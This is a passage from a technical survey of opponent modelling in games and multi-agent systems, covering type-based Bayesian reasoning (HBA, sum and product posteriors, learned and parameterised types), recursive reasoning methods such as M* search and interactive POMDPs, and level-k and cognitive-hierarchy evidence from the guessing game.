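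Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA on 427 visitors to the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition. Of these, 186 played the prisoner's dilemma, each in one 20-round match against HBA and another against a program that used conditional action counts. HBA had five types, including "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, and planned up to ten rounds ahead. In over 28% of its matches, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the counting program. HBA's average payoff was not significantly different from the counting program's, so the extra cooperation mainly benefited the human players.

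### Product and sum posteriors

The update in the worked example multiplies the probabilities of the observed moves, which gives the product posterior. If the opponent has one fixed type, and that type is on the list with a positive prior, the predictions eventually become correct. Albrecht and colleagues prove this by extending a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer.

A modeller can predict an opponent's actions correctly without identifying its type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two types that both cooperate as long as the modeller does. After the modeller defects, the first type begins to defect forever with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. If the modeller never defects, both types behave identically and the modeller cannot tell them apart. If the modeller defects once and the opponent immediately begins to defect forever, the posterior odds, starting from equal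 odds, move to 5 to 1 in favour of the second type and stay there.

The product posterior can become undefined when the opponent changes type. In another of their examples, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the opponent's type is drawn at random each round. Once the opponent has played both actions, each type has given probability zero to an action that was played, so both products are zero and cannot be normalised.

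In the running example, every type gives every move some chance, so the product never reaches zero, but it can take a long time to recover. If an opponent copies 16 of the modeller's moves in 20 rounds, the odds favour the copier over the uniform player by nearly 10,000 to 1. If the opponent then starts choosing moves uniformly at random, the odds take about 18 more rounds on average to return to even.

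The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

L(H | θ) = π(b₁ | H₁, θ) + π(b₂ | H₂, θ) + … .

L replaces the product in Bayes' rule, so a wrong prediction leaves a type's total unchanged instead of erasing it. In the example with A and B, each total grows in about half the rounds, so the posterior correctly approaches 1/2 for each type.

But the sum posterior can fail to converge on the right type even when the opponent never changes. Suppose the opponent always plays A, and the list contains only that type and one that plays A half the time. Each round adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's, so the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3. The product posterior would quickly converge on the right type.

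The running example has the same problem. After the three copied moves, the sums are 1 for the uniform player, 1 for the rock-leaning player and 2.4 for the copier. This gives the copier a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.88. If the modeller plays its three moves equally often, that probability approaches about 0.50 over a long match against a real copier.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior learns the true distribution if two measures approach zero over time: the average overlap, which measures how often different types could have chosen the same action, and the average stochasticity, which measures how much the types randomise. They argue that learning agents often randomise less as they gain experience, and that designers should avoid listing similar types anyway. The conditions are hard to meet in games like rock-paper-scissors, where good players randomise on purpose.

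With several opponents, separate sum posteriors also miss coordination, such as the two defenders always covering opposite sides. A correlated posterior scores each combination of types by multiplying the players' probabilities within each round and adding these products across rounds. It converges to the right distribution under the same two conditions but takes more computation.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a version of the sum posterior that gives recent rounds more weight. They tested it in level-based foraging, where agents on a grid collect items. Each agent and item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. When a partner switched between four known types every 10 to 20 steps, the weighted version did as well as a program that was always told the partner's current type, while the product posterior did significantly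 worse.

At the exhibition, 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors. HBA used six types, including a perfect copier and a player who repeats a move until it loses. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy weighted the rounds so that only the last six counted. HBA's winning rate was 53.7%, against 44.0% for a program that counted moves conditioned on the previous round, though again the two programs' average payoffs were not significantly different. The most probable type changed every 2.5 rounds on average. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy interpret this as a sign that people often switch strategies, but it could also mean that none of the six types fitted well for long.

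### Whether the starting beliefs matter

The modeller's starting beliefs may seem unimportant if it can identify the copier in a few moves. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether these beliefs matter, using 78 repeated games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. Both players prefer the same outcome in 21 of the games and different outcomes in the other 57.

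HBA always had ten types to choose from, including the opponent's true type. The other nine came from one of three methods. The first produced players who lead, follow or punish in pursuit of a target sequence of moves. The other two used simulated evolution, one to produce decision trees and the other to produce small neural networks. HBA faced three kinds of opponent: a randomly generated type for 100 rounds, a fictitious player for 10,000 rounds, and a fictitious player whose counts depended on the previous round, also for 10,000 rounds.

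They compared ten priors. The uniform prior treated all types equally, and the random prior concentrated almost all the probability on a random half of them. Four "value" priors each favoured types against which one measure would be high over the first five rounds if HBA played optimally. The four measures were HBA's payoff, the opponent's payoff, and the sum and product of the two. Each type's probability was proportional to the tenth power of the measure, so a type worth 20 points to HBA started out almost 18 times as likely as one worth 15. The last four priors used the same measures in an optimisation problem designed to limit the loss from planning against the wrong type.

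HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and usually in under 20. Yet the prior affected payoffs thousands of rounds later. The effects were often statistically significant but not large. In the three examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot, average payoffs under the different priors differ by at most about 0.2 points.

The differences last because the prior influences HBA's first actions, and the opponent reacts to them. In an extreme case from the prisoner's dilemma, a modeller starts out convinced that its opponent always cooperates, so it defects immediately. If the opponent is really a trigger player, the modeller discovers its mistake in the next round, but from then on it can earn at most 1 point a round, whereas cooperation would have earned it 3.

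Looking further ahead can reduce or increase the influence of the prior. With a long enough horizon, a planner can recognise a bad start and steer the opponent towards better play, if that is still possible. With a very short horizon, different priors may lead to the same first move because the types seem alike. A somewhat longer horizon shows how the types differ, so the prior begins to affect that move.

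The value priors had consistent effects. Priors that favoured types profitable for HBA tended to raise its payoffs, and priors that favoured types that do well themselves tended to raise the opponent's payoffs and the total. The random prior had no such effect, so the benefit did not come just from concentrating on fewer types. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. HBA starts by acting as if its opponent is favourable, and its early moves can lead to good results if that is true. If it is false, HBA usually detects this quickly. But the true type was always on the list in these experiments, so they don't show how much harm optimism does when the true type is missing.

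### Where the types come from

Experts can write types by hand, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did for the exhibition, or a program can generate them from the rules of a game, as in the study of priors. A modeller can also learn types from earlier partners or opponents. Barrett, Stone and colleagues tested this in *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (2013), using the pursuit game, where four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a 20-by-20 grid.

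Computer science students had written the predators for a class, without knowing that their programs would be paired with unfamiliar teammates. Barrett and colleagues observed 29 of these teams for 50,000 steps each and trained one decision tree per team to predict its predators' moves. The features were the positions of the prey and the other predators, which cells beside the prey were occupied, and the predator's last two actions. Each tree served as one type.

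Learned types are imperfect, and under Bayes' rule a single action that a tree considers impossible would eliminate it. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a gentler update, which multiplies a type's probability by

1 − 0.1 × (1 − probability the type gave to the observed action).

Even a completely wrong prediction now reduces a type's weight by only 10%. In the rock-paper-scissors example, three copied moves would raise the copier's probability only from 0.33 to 0.37, compared with 0.88 under Bayes' rule. This protects the modeller against bad models but sacrifices much of the speed of type-based reasoning.

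The agent chose its moves by simulating many possible continuations. It drew one type at the start of each simulation and kept it to the end, because switching types partway could lead to positions that no type would produce. In the tests, the agent replaced one member of a student team whose model was not on the agent's list. Over 1,000 runs, teams with the replacement captured significantly more prey than the original teams. The result also held for 12 stronger teams from another class. Still, some of the student programs were poor, so part of the improvement probably came from replacing a weak player with a good planner.

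This kind of planning is harder in soccer, where a simulation has to predict continuous movement. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) instead learns a complete policy for playing with each earlier team. For each team, its method, PLASTIC-Policy, learns the policy by trial and error and stores past situations along with what happened next. In a new match, the agent compares what happens with these records to update the probability that its teammates resemble each earlier team, using the gentler rule. It then follows the policy for the most likely team. This is close to opponent classification with prepared replies, except that the agent revises its probabilities after every step.

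Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues designed the method for simulated soccer attacks with two or four attackers, using seven existing teams as possible partners. They present both approaches under the name PLASTIC. They acknowledge that the method relies on some similarity between old and new teammates, which they did nothing to ensure in their tests.

The list can also grow. Albrecht and Stone's survey describes a method by Rovatsos and colleagues in which the modeller either matches a new agent to the closest known type or adds a new automaton to the list, until the list reaches a size limit.

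Language models can also supply the types. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) introduces LIRAS, which uses a language model to generate an agent's possible goals and beliefs from a description of its situation. LIRAS starts with a uniform prior over these possibilities and assumes that the agent acts roughly rationally. ROTE, the program-writing system described earlier, also produces a weighted list, but it requires some observed moves first.

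*ReCollab* (2025) uses a language model to identify a teammate's type from a fixed list. The model receives written descriptions of the types and a summary of the teammate's behaviour, such as how often the teammate took each action. It returns the type it rates most likely, a confidence level and its reasons, and the agent then uses the policy trained for that type. *RecBayes* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to cases where the agent may not know its team's task. In the experiments, the agent has to identify the team, the task or both.

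### Types with adjustable parameters

Small variations between strategies can make the list long. The copier repeats 80% of the modeller's moves, but another player might repeat 60% or 95%. A type with three such parameters would need 1,000 entries to cover every combination of ten values for each. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) instead keep one entry for each type and estimate its parameters during play.

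Suppose the copier's rate, c, is unknown, and the opponent copies eight of ten moves. The probability of these observations is proportional to c⁸ × (1 − c)², which is highest at c = 0.8. A Bayesian modeller that started with all rates equally likely would estimate 0.75. For more complicated types, the modeller may have to run the program with different parameter values to see what it predicts. Albrecht and Stone compared three ways of using such trial runs:

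- **Gradient ascent** moves the estimate in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. It does not retain evidence from earlier actions.
- **Approximate Bayesian updating** represents the belief about each parameter as a polynomial curve and multiplies it by a new curve after every action.
- **Global optimisation** searches for the combination of values that best explains the whole history.

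Changing a parameter can also make a type's memory out of date. For example, a player who discounts old moves by 5% a round has different running totals from one who discounts them by 10%, so a modeller that revises its estimate of the discount may have to recalculate the totals from the start of the match.

To save time, the modeller can update the parameters of only one type after each action. Updating the most probable types most often is risky, because early beliefs may favour the wrong type. Albrecht and Stone got better results by favouring types whose parameter estimates were still changing, while occasionally updating the others. In their experiments, this performed about as well as updating all four types and took roughly a quarter of the time.

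They tested the method in 500 foraging problems on each of two grids. The other agents were leaders, who choose their own targets, or followers, who try to work out a leader's target. The unknown parameters were each agent's skill level and how far and how widely it could see. With the correct parameters for the true type, the modeller's team collected everything in time in 98% of the problems on the smaller grid and 79% on the larger one. With random parameters, it did so in 71% and 41%.

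All three estimation methods gave results between these extremes, and global optimisation completed the most problems. Its estimates of individual parameters were less accurate on average than the Bayesian ones, but it more often found a combination of parameter values that worked. It took about a second per update, compared with 0.05 seconds for the Bayesian method.

Wrong parameters also led the modeller to the wrong type. With the correct parameters, the true type had an average probability of 0.975 by the end of a problem on the smaller grid. The average was 0.31 with random parameters, 0.40 with Bayesian updating, and 0.48 with global optimisation, or 0.57 when the search tried five times as many values. In all these cases, the most probable type ended with an average probability above 0.9, so the modeller was often nearly certain of the wrong type.

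## Recursive reasoning about what the opponent thinks

In recursive reasoning, the modeller derives the opponent's strategy by working out the opponent's best move, given what the opponent wants and what it expects the modeller to do. A list of types, by contrast, helps only if someone has thought of that strategy, or something close to it, before the match.

Recursive reasoning is most useful against an opponent who is also a modeller. Suppose the modeller has played paper for 20 rounds, and the opponent has played 10 rocks, 5 papers and 5 scissors. Based on these counts, the modeller should play paper again. But if the opponent has been counting too, it now expects paper and will play scissors. A modeller that relies on counts will lose three rounds before it switches to rock, and by then the opponent may have changed again. The opponent's earlier moves don't help predict the switch to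 scissors because it made them when it expected something else. A modeller that considers what the opponent has seen can predict the first scissors.

Recursive reasoning can predict the first move of a match, when there are no past actions to count. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, write that patterns learned from past actions can mislead when circumstances change. They consider deeper recursive models potentially more accurate but very slow.

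An equilibrium strategy needs no history of the opponent's play, but *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) objects that a game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. An equilibrium also doesn't specify what to do if the other player is not following it.

### Levels in rock-paper-scissors

The recursion has to start from a level-0 player. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors this player always opens with rock. A level-1 player expects rock and plays paper. A level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and plays rock, the same move as the level-0 player.

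To beat a level-k player, the modeller has to play at level k+1. The table shows what happens when the modeller guesses the opponent's level correctly and when it guesses wrong.

| Modeller's guess | Modeller plays | Opponent is level 0 (rock) | Opponent is level 1 (paper) | Opponent is level 2 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Paper | Win | Tie | Loss |
| Level 1 | Scissors | Loss | Win | Tie |
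| Level 2 | Rock | Tie | Loss | Win |

In rock-paper-scissors, a modeller that underestimates its opponent by one level ties instead of winning, and one that underestimates it by two levels loses. Overestimating by just one level also loses, so reasoning further is not always safer. For example, a modeller that plays scissors to beat a level-1 player loses to a level-0 player who favours rock.

The predictions also depend on the guess about level 0. If level 0 plays paper, the move at every higher level shifts by one place in the cycle. If level 0 chooses at random with equal probabilities, a level-1 player has no best move, so the recursion predicts nothing.

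### M* search

Programs for games such as chess and checkers search a tree of possible continuations. They usually cannot reach the end of the game, so they use an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. The standard method, minimax, assumes the opponent uses the same evaluation function and always picks the reply that is worst for the program.

*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) introduced M*, an algorithm that simulates the opponent's search. Its opponent model consists of the opponent's evaluation function and the opponent's model of the program, which can contain a further model, and so on.

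Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a thesis on this kind of search, gives a small example. The modeller can make move A or move B. After A, both evaluation functions lead the opponent to the same reply, which the modeller scores at 7. After B, the opponent has two replies:

| Reply to B | Modeller's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |

Both scores are from the modeller's point of view, so the opponent prefers low numbers. With minimax, the modeller uses only its own scores, so it expects the second reply to B, worth 6, and chooses A, worth 7. With a model of the opponent's evaluation, the modeller expects the first reply and chooses B, worth 8. If the model is wrong and the opponent shares the modeller's evaluation, B yields only 6. The possible gain and loss are both 1 here, so the modeller should rely on the model only if it is more than 50% likely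 to be right.

In general, M* has a series of evaluation functions. V₀ belongs to the modeller, V₁ to the opponent, V₂ to the modeller as the opponent imagines it, and so on up to Vₙ. The value vᵢ of a position is found as follows:

- Where the search stops, vᵢ = Vᵢ.
- Where the owner of Vᵢ moves, vᵢ is the value of the move that is best for that player.
- Where the other side moves, vᵢ is the value of the move that the player with Vᵢ₊₁ would choose.

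The innermost player uses minimax. With n = 0 there is no opponent model, so M* is minimax. The example above has n = 1, a case that Iida and colleagues developed independently as opponent-model search.

A larger tree in Sang and Chen (2008), *Beyond Minimax*, shows how a second level can change the decision again. Each outcome has two scores. The modeller wants the first to be high, and the opponent wants the second to be low. The modeller first chooses R, S or T. After R, the opponent chooses between (4, 7) and (8, 9). After T, it chooses between (9, 4) and (1, 5). After S, the opponent can end the game at (2, 5) or move to U or V. At U or V, the modeller chooses a pair of outcomes, and the opponent picks one outcome from that pair.

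| Position | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| U | (7, 4) or (11, 5) | (5, 6) or (10, 3) |
| V | (3, 8) or (1, 9) | (6, 7) or (2, 2) |

The modeller's estimate of each opening move depends on the depth of its model:

| Depth | R | S | T | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimax) | 4 | 2 | 1 | R |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 | S |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | T |

At depth 1, the modeller knows the opponent's scores and assumes that the opponent runs minimax on them. The opponent expects a final score of 4 at U and 8 at V, so after S it moves to U. It expects the modeller to choose the first pair next, but the modeller chooses the second, which leads to (10, 3).

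At depth 2, the opponent also knows the modeller's scores and assumes that the modeller runs minimax on them. It expects the modeller to choose the second pair at V, which would lead to (2, 2), the opponent's best outcome, so after S it moves to V. The modeller can do better there with the first pair, but that only gives (3, 8). S is therefore worth 3, and the modeller plays T for 9.

The evidence for M* in real games is limited. According to Donkers, it did better than minimax in checkers when it had a correct model, especially if the opponent searched much less deeply or evaluated positions badly. But those experiments used only one-level models, so they don't show that deeper nesting helps. In Othello, a related method by Gao and colleagues gained at most 4% over minimax, even with perfect knowledge of the opponent's evaluation function. Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was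 less widely applicable than researchers had expected.

Wrong models also did harm in the checkers tests. Carmel and Markovitch's earlier report, *The M∗ Algorithm* (1994), gives a more cautious version for when the modeller knows a bound on the model's error. This version approaches minimax as the bound grows. The report also describes how to learn the opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its moves. The learner needed only a few examples to predict a fixed opponent almost perfectly, provided its list of features included all those the opponent used.

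### The Recursive Modeling Method

M* is designed for games in which players take turns. When they choose at the same time, the modeller can represent the decision with a payoff matrix, a table of its payoffs for every combination of actions. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, build their Recursive Modeling Method from such tables. The modeller has its own matrix and a set of alternative models of the other player, each with a probability. A model can take three forms:

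- An **intentional** model gives the other player its own payoff matrix and its own models of the modeller. It assumes that the player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.
- A **no-information** model gives every action the same probability.
- A **sub-intentional** model predicts behaviour without assuming rationality. If the "player" might be a piece of furniture, for example, this model predicts that it will stay put.

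Intentional models can contain further intentional models, but the modeller eventually runs out of knowledge about what the other player thinks. The recursion then ends in a no-information model. The modeller solves the innermost decisions first and passes the resulting probabilities up to the next level.

In their example, two robots gather information at a hazardous site. An observation from a low point is worth 2 and one from a high point is worth 4. Both robots benefit from all the information, but each pays only for its own travel. The first robot pays 1 to reach the low point and 2 to reach the high point, while the second pays 2 and 1. These are the first robot's payoffs:

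| First robot | Second goes to low point | Second goes to high point | Second stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| High point | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second robot's payoffs are:

| Second robot | First goes to low point | First goes to high point | First stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low point | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| High point | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Stays put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

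Trees may hide the high point from the second robot. The first robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that the second can see it, and has no idea what the second expects it to do. It reasons as follows:

1. If the second robot can't see the high point, it considers only the low point and staying put, for both robots. With equal probabilities for the first robot's two actions, going to the low point earns 0 and staying put earns 1, so it stays put.
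2. If it can see the high point, it gives the first robot's three actions equal probabilities. Its expected payoffs are 1.33 for the low point, 3.67 for the high point and 2 for staying put. It therefore goes to the high point.
3. The second robot will therefore go to the high point with probability 0.1 and stay put with probability 0.9. The first robot expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from the low point, 2 from the high point and 0.4 from staying put.

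The first robot goes to the high point, but this choice depends on the probability p that the second robot can see through the trees. The first robot earns 1 + 4p on average at the low point and 2 at the high point, so it should go to the low point if p exceeds 1/4.

The no-information model is useful here because some actions yield higher payoffs than others even when the modeller has no idea what the other robot will do. In rock-paper-scissors, all replies to the no-information model are equally good. The method splits ties equally, so it predicts each move with probability 1/3 however many levels of reasoning it adds.

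### Interactive POMDPs

The Recursive Modeling Method solves one decision at a time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended it to long interactions in which each player sees only part of what happens and keeps learning.

One approach to recursive reasoning starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe a single agent that acts without seeing the true state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. In a plain POMDP, any other agent is part of the environment's random noise, which has fixed probabilities, so the agent can't learn about the other agent's habits, let alone its beliefs.

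An interactive POMDP extends the physical state s to an interactive state (s, m), where m is a model of the opponent. As in the earlier method, the models may be intentional or sub-intentional. A sub-intentional model might be fictitious play or a small automaton. In an intentional model, the opponent has beliefs, payoffs, possible actions and means of observation, and chooses optimally given these. The opponent's beliefs may also cover models of the modeller.

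After the modeller takes action a and observes o, it updates its belief B as follows:

B′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ_(s, m) B(s, m) Σ_b P(b | m) × T(s, a, b, s′) × O(o | s′, a, b) × Σ_q O₂(q | s′, a, b) × U(m, b, q, m′).

Here P(b | m) is the probability that an opponent with model m takes action b. T is the probability that the two actions lead to the new state s′, and O is the probability that the modeller then observes o. The last sum is over each observation q the opponent might have made, weighted by its probability O₂. U is 1 if an opponent with model m would reach model m′ after doing b and seeing q, and 0 otherwise. The modeller therefore updates its own beliefs and simulates how the opponent updates its beliefs.

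Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, after either player opens a door, the tiger is again placed behind a random door. Each player can also hear, with 90% accuracy, whether the other's door creaks.

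Suppose neither player knows where the tiger is, and the modeller knows that the opponent doesn't know. Suppose also that the opponent plans only one round ahead. Opening a door is then worthwhile for the opponent only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it 85% sure, so it listens twice. Two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

The modeller cannot hear what the opponent heard, but it can calculate that two growls match with probability

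0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

The modeller therefore expects the opponent to open a door in the third round with probability 0.745. If that happens, everything the modeller has heard about the tiger stops being informative. If the modeller listens in the third round, the probability of hearing no creak is 0.05 if the opponent opened a door and 0.9 if it did not. Hearing no creak would alone reduce the probability that a door was opened from 0.745 to 0.14, so the earlier growls would probably still be informative. A plain POMDP with fixed noise could not have singled out the third round as the one in which the opponent was likely to open a door.

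Beliefs about beliefs could continue forever, so a practical version needs a lowest level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 and sub-intentional models, a level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models, and so on. The modeller solves the level-0 problems first and uses the predicted actions to solve level 1, as in the robot example.

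### What each extra level costs

Each model at one level needs its own set of models at the level below. If the modeller considers M models at every level, solving an interactive POMDP with l levels requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about 1,000. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve. No efficient general algorithm is known when the number of rounds is limited, and no algorithm can solve every case when it is unlimited. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, considers exact solutions feasible only in the simplest settings.

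M* has a similar problem, because the number of calls to its basic form grows exponentially with the number of nested models. Donkers describes a version that goes through the tree once and keeps one value per model at each position. It visits fewer positions but evaluates more of them. Minimax programs save time by skipping branches that cannot affect the result. Carmel and Markovitch showed that M* cannot do this in general, but that it can if the two sides' evaluation functions differ by no more than a known amount.

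Secret goals also multiply the models. Søndberg-Jeppesen, Jensen and Zeng (2013), in *Opponent Modeling in a PGM framework*, give an example in which each player has one of three goals that only it knows. With three levels, the modeller has one decision problem of its own, three for the opponent and nine for the modeller as the opponent imagines it, which makes 13. It also needs probabilities linking them. The modeller gives the opponent's three possible goals probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It thinks that an opponent with each of these goals would give the modeller's true goal a probability of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. On average, it therefore expects the opponent to give its true goal a probability of

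0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.29.

If the opponent's moves are hidden as well, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues reduce the work by letting the innermost player look fewer moves ahead. They can also assume that a hidden goal will become known later, so much of the earlier history no longer matters to the plan.

Other approximations remove redundant models. Doshi et al. group models that are likely to lead to the same behaviour, keep only a few representatives from each group, and bound the resulting error. This makes sense because the modeller needs to know what the opponent will do, and many different beliefs lead to the same action. For example, in the tiger game, an opponent that plans one round ahead listens whether it is 50% or 85% sure where the tiger is.

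Vidal and Durfee instead expand a model only if this is likely to change the modeller's own action. In the robot example, the first robot could add a level in which the second robot, if it can see the high point, expects the first to go there. The second robot would then prefer the low point or staying put, each worth 4, to the high point, worth 3. This changes the first robot's prediction, but it should still go to the high point, so the extra calculation has no benefit.

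Their algorithm starts with only the modeller's payoff matrix and treats the other agents as choosing at random. It estimates how much the modeller would gain by expanding each unexplored model, subtracts the cost of the time, and expands the most promising one. It stops when no expansion is expected to pay for itself. They tested it in the pursuit game, again with four predators and one prey:

| Method | Models expanded | Average time to trap the prey |
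|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | Never |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 |

Selective expansion came close to the full four-level result with about a tenth of the models. A simple greedy method took 42.0. But selective expansion has to estimate what each expansion would reveal before making it. These estimates usually come from previous experience, so it may save less in an unfamiliar game.

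### Searching with models already in hand

Recursive reasoning takes a lot of computation, but planning can be easier with a prediction of the opponent's strategy than without one. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, show this for two-player games in which the opponent has private information, such as simplified versions of bridge.

In their example, the opponent has one of five equally likely hands and plays a or b. The modeller sees this move but not the hand, then chooses a reply. The table shows which hands each reply beats.

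| Opponent's move | Modeller's reply | Modeller wins against |
|---|---|---|
| a | Left | Hands 1, 2 and 3 |
| a | Right | Hands 4 and 5 |
| b | Left | Hands 1 and 2 |
| b | Right | Hands 3, 4 and 5 |

If the modeller knows nothing about the opponent's strategy, the best fixed plan guarantees a win 2/5 of the time, and randomising raises this to 1/2. A model might instead predict that the opponent plays a with hands 1 and 2, b with hands 4 and 5, and either move with equal probability with hand 3. The modeller can then reply left to a and right to b, and win every time.

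A model of the opponent also makes the best plan easier to compute. Finding the best fixed plan against an unknown opponent is NP-hard in these games. With one given model, the game becomes a single-player problem that can be solved in time proportional to the size of the game tree times the number of possible hands. If the modeller has several models with known probabilities, it can merge them into one.

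Li and colleagues apply these searches to recursive reasoning. A level-k player assumes that its opponent reasons at some lower level, and the strategies found for the lower levels serve as the given models. They also cite work by You and colleagues (2023) on robots that assist people. In that work, the human plans as if they also controlled the robot, which gives a set of likely human strategies. The robot then plans a best response to a mixture of those strategies.

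### What the recursion takes for granted

Except in the base model and any sub-intentional models, recursive reasoning assumes that the opponent chooses well given its beliefs. As with utility reconstruction, this doesn't fit the rock-leaning player. The copier is more ambiguous, because when it copies the modeller's rock, it could be a reasoner who expects scissors next and plays the best reply. But a reasoner would give up this expectation after being wrong several times, while a player who simply copies would carry on.

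A move that no rational player would make causes a further difficulty. Donkers describes a dispute among game theorists about whether to treat such a move as a slip by a player who will be rational from now on, or as evidence that the player was never rational. The recursion doesn't settle which interpretation is right, but the best reply may depend on the answer.

The modeller also has to know or guess the opponent's payoffs. This is easy in rock-paper-scissors, where both sides want to win. It was harder for the robot, which had to estimate another robot's travel costs and line of sight. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume in their tiger example that the modeller knows everything about the opponent except its beliefs.

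The modeller has to reason one step deeper than the opponent, and two players cannot both do that. Suppose both players in Sang and Chen's tree reason at depth 1. The modeller plays S and expects (10, 3), while the opponent moves to V and expects (2, 2). They end at (3, 8), which is worse for both than the (4, 7) they would have reached if both had used minimax. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a modeller with a limited number of levels can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, which leaves it open to deception. Adding levels can't completely remove the problem, because a perfect modeller would have to model an opponent that is perfectly modelling it.

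A modeller can reduce the risk of assuming the wrong level by spreading its belief over several levels. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors level 0 plays rock, level 1 plays paper and level 2 plays scissors, and the modeller gives these levels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Paper is then the best move, with an expected score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, paper loses 0.1 on average and scissors gains 0.3. The best move therefore depends on how deeply real opponents reason, which the recursion does not determine.

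## How deeply opponents actually reason

A modeller that uses recursive reasoning needs to know how many levels deep its opponents reason. Economists have estimated this from people's first moves in unfamiliar games, where players have no history to learn from and can only predict each other's moves by reasoning about one another.

### The guessing game

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. If everyone picked the same number above 0, any of them could do better by going lower.

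Level-k players stop before they get to 0. If level-0 players choose at random, their average guess is 50, so a level-1 player picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. The guess at level k is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Each level of reasoning leads to a different number, so even a single guess is evidence of how deeply a player reasons. A single move in rock-paper-scissors is weaker evidence, because levels 0 and 3 play the same move.

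In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game for four rounds in groups of 15 to 18, with a prize of about $13 a round. The average first guess was 36.7. Nobody picked 0, and 10% picked numbers above 67, although two thirds of the average can never be that high. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or beyond. When Nagel changed the multiplier to one half for other groups, guesses gathered around 25 and 12.5, the new level-1 and level-2 numbers, so people were not just picking favourite numbers.

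The target in the two-thirds game was about 25, closest to the level-2 guess. A level-3 player would have missed it by slightly more than a level-1 player, and an equilibrium player by far more than either.

Guesses fell over the four rounds, with the median in one group dropping from 33 to 10. Most of the fall came from a lower starting point rather than deeper reasoning. Players saw all the guesses after each round, so they had no reason to keep starting from 50. Nagel therefore measured each later guess from the previous round's average. By this measure, level 2 was the most common level in every later round, with between 31% and 48% of guesses. The share at level 3 rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, so some people may have reasoned more deeply with practice.

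A guess shows the level at which someone played, which may not be the deepest level they can reach. A person who knows that the equilibrium is 0 may still guess 25 because they expect everyone else to stop early. The distinction does not matter for predicting that one guess, but the same person might play at a deeper level against opponents they think are cleverer.

### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-k player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead assume that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

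f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level in the population. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but doesn't realise that anyone else reasons as deeply as they do. They therefore believe that the share of level-h players, for h below k, is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)).

With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game, this player expects an average of

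0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40,

and picks two thirds of that, or 26.7. The table compares the two models.

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
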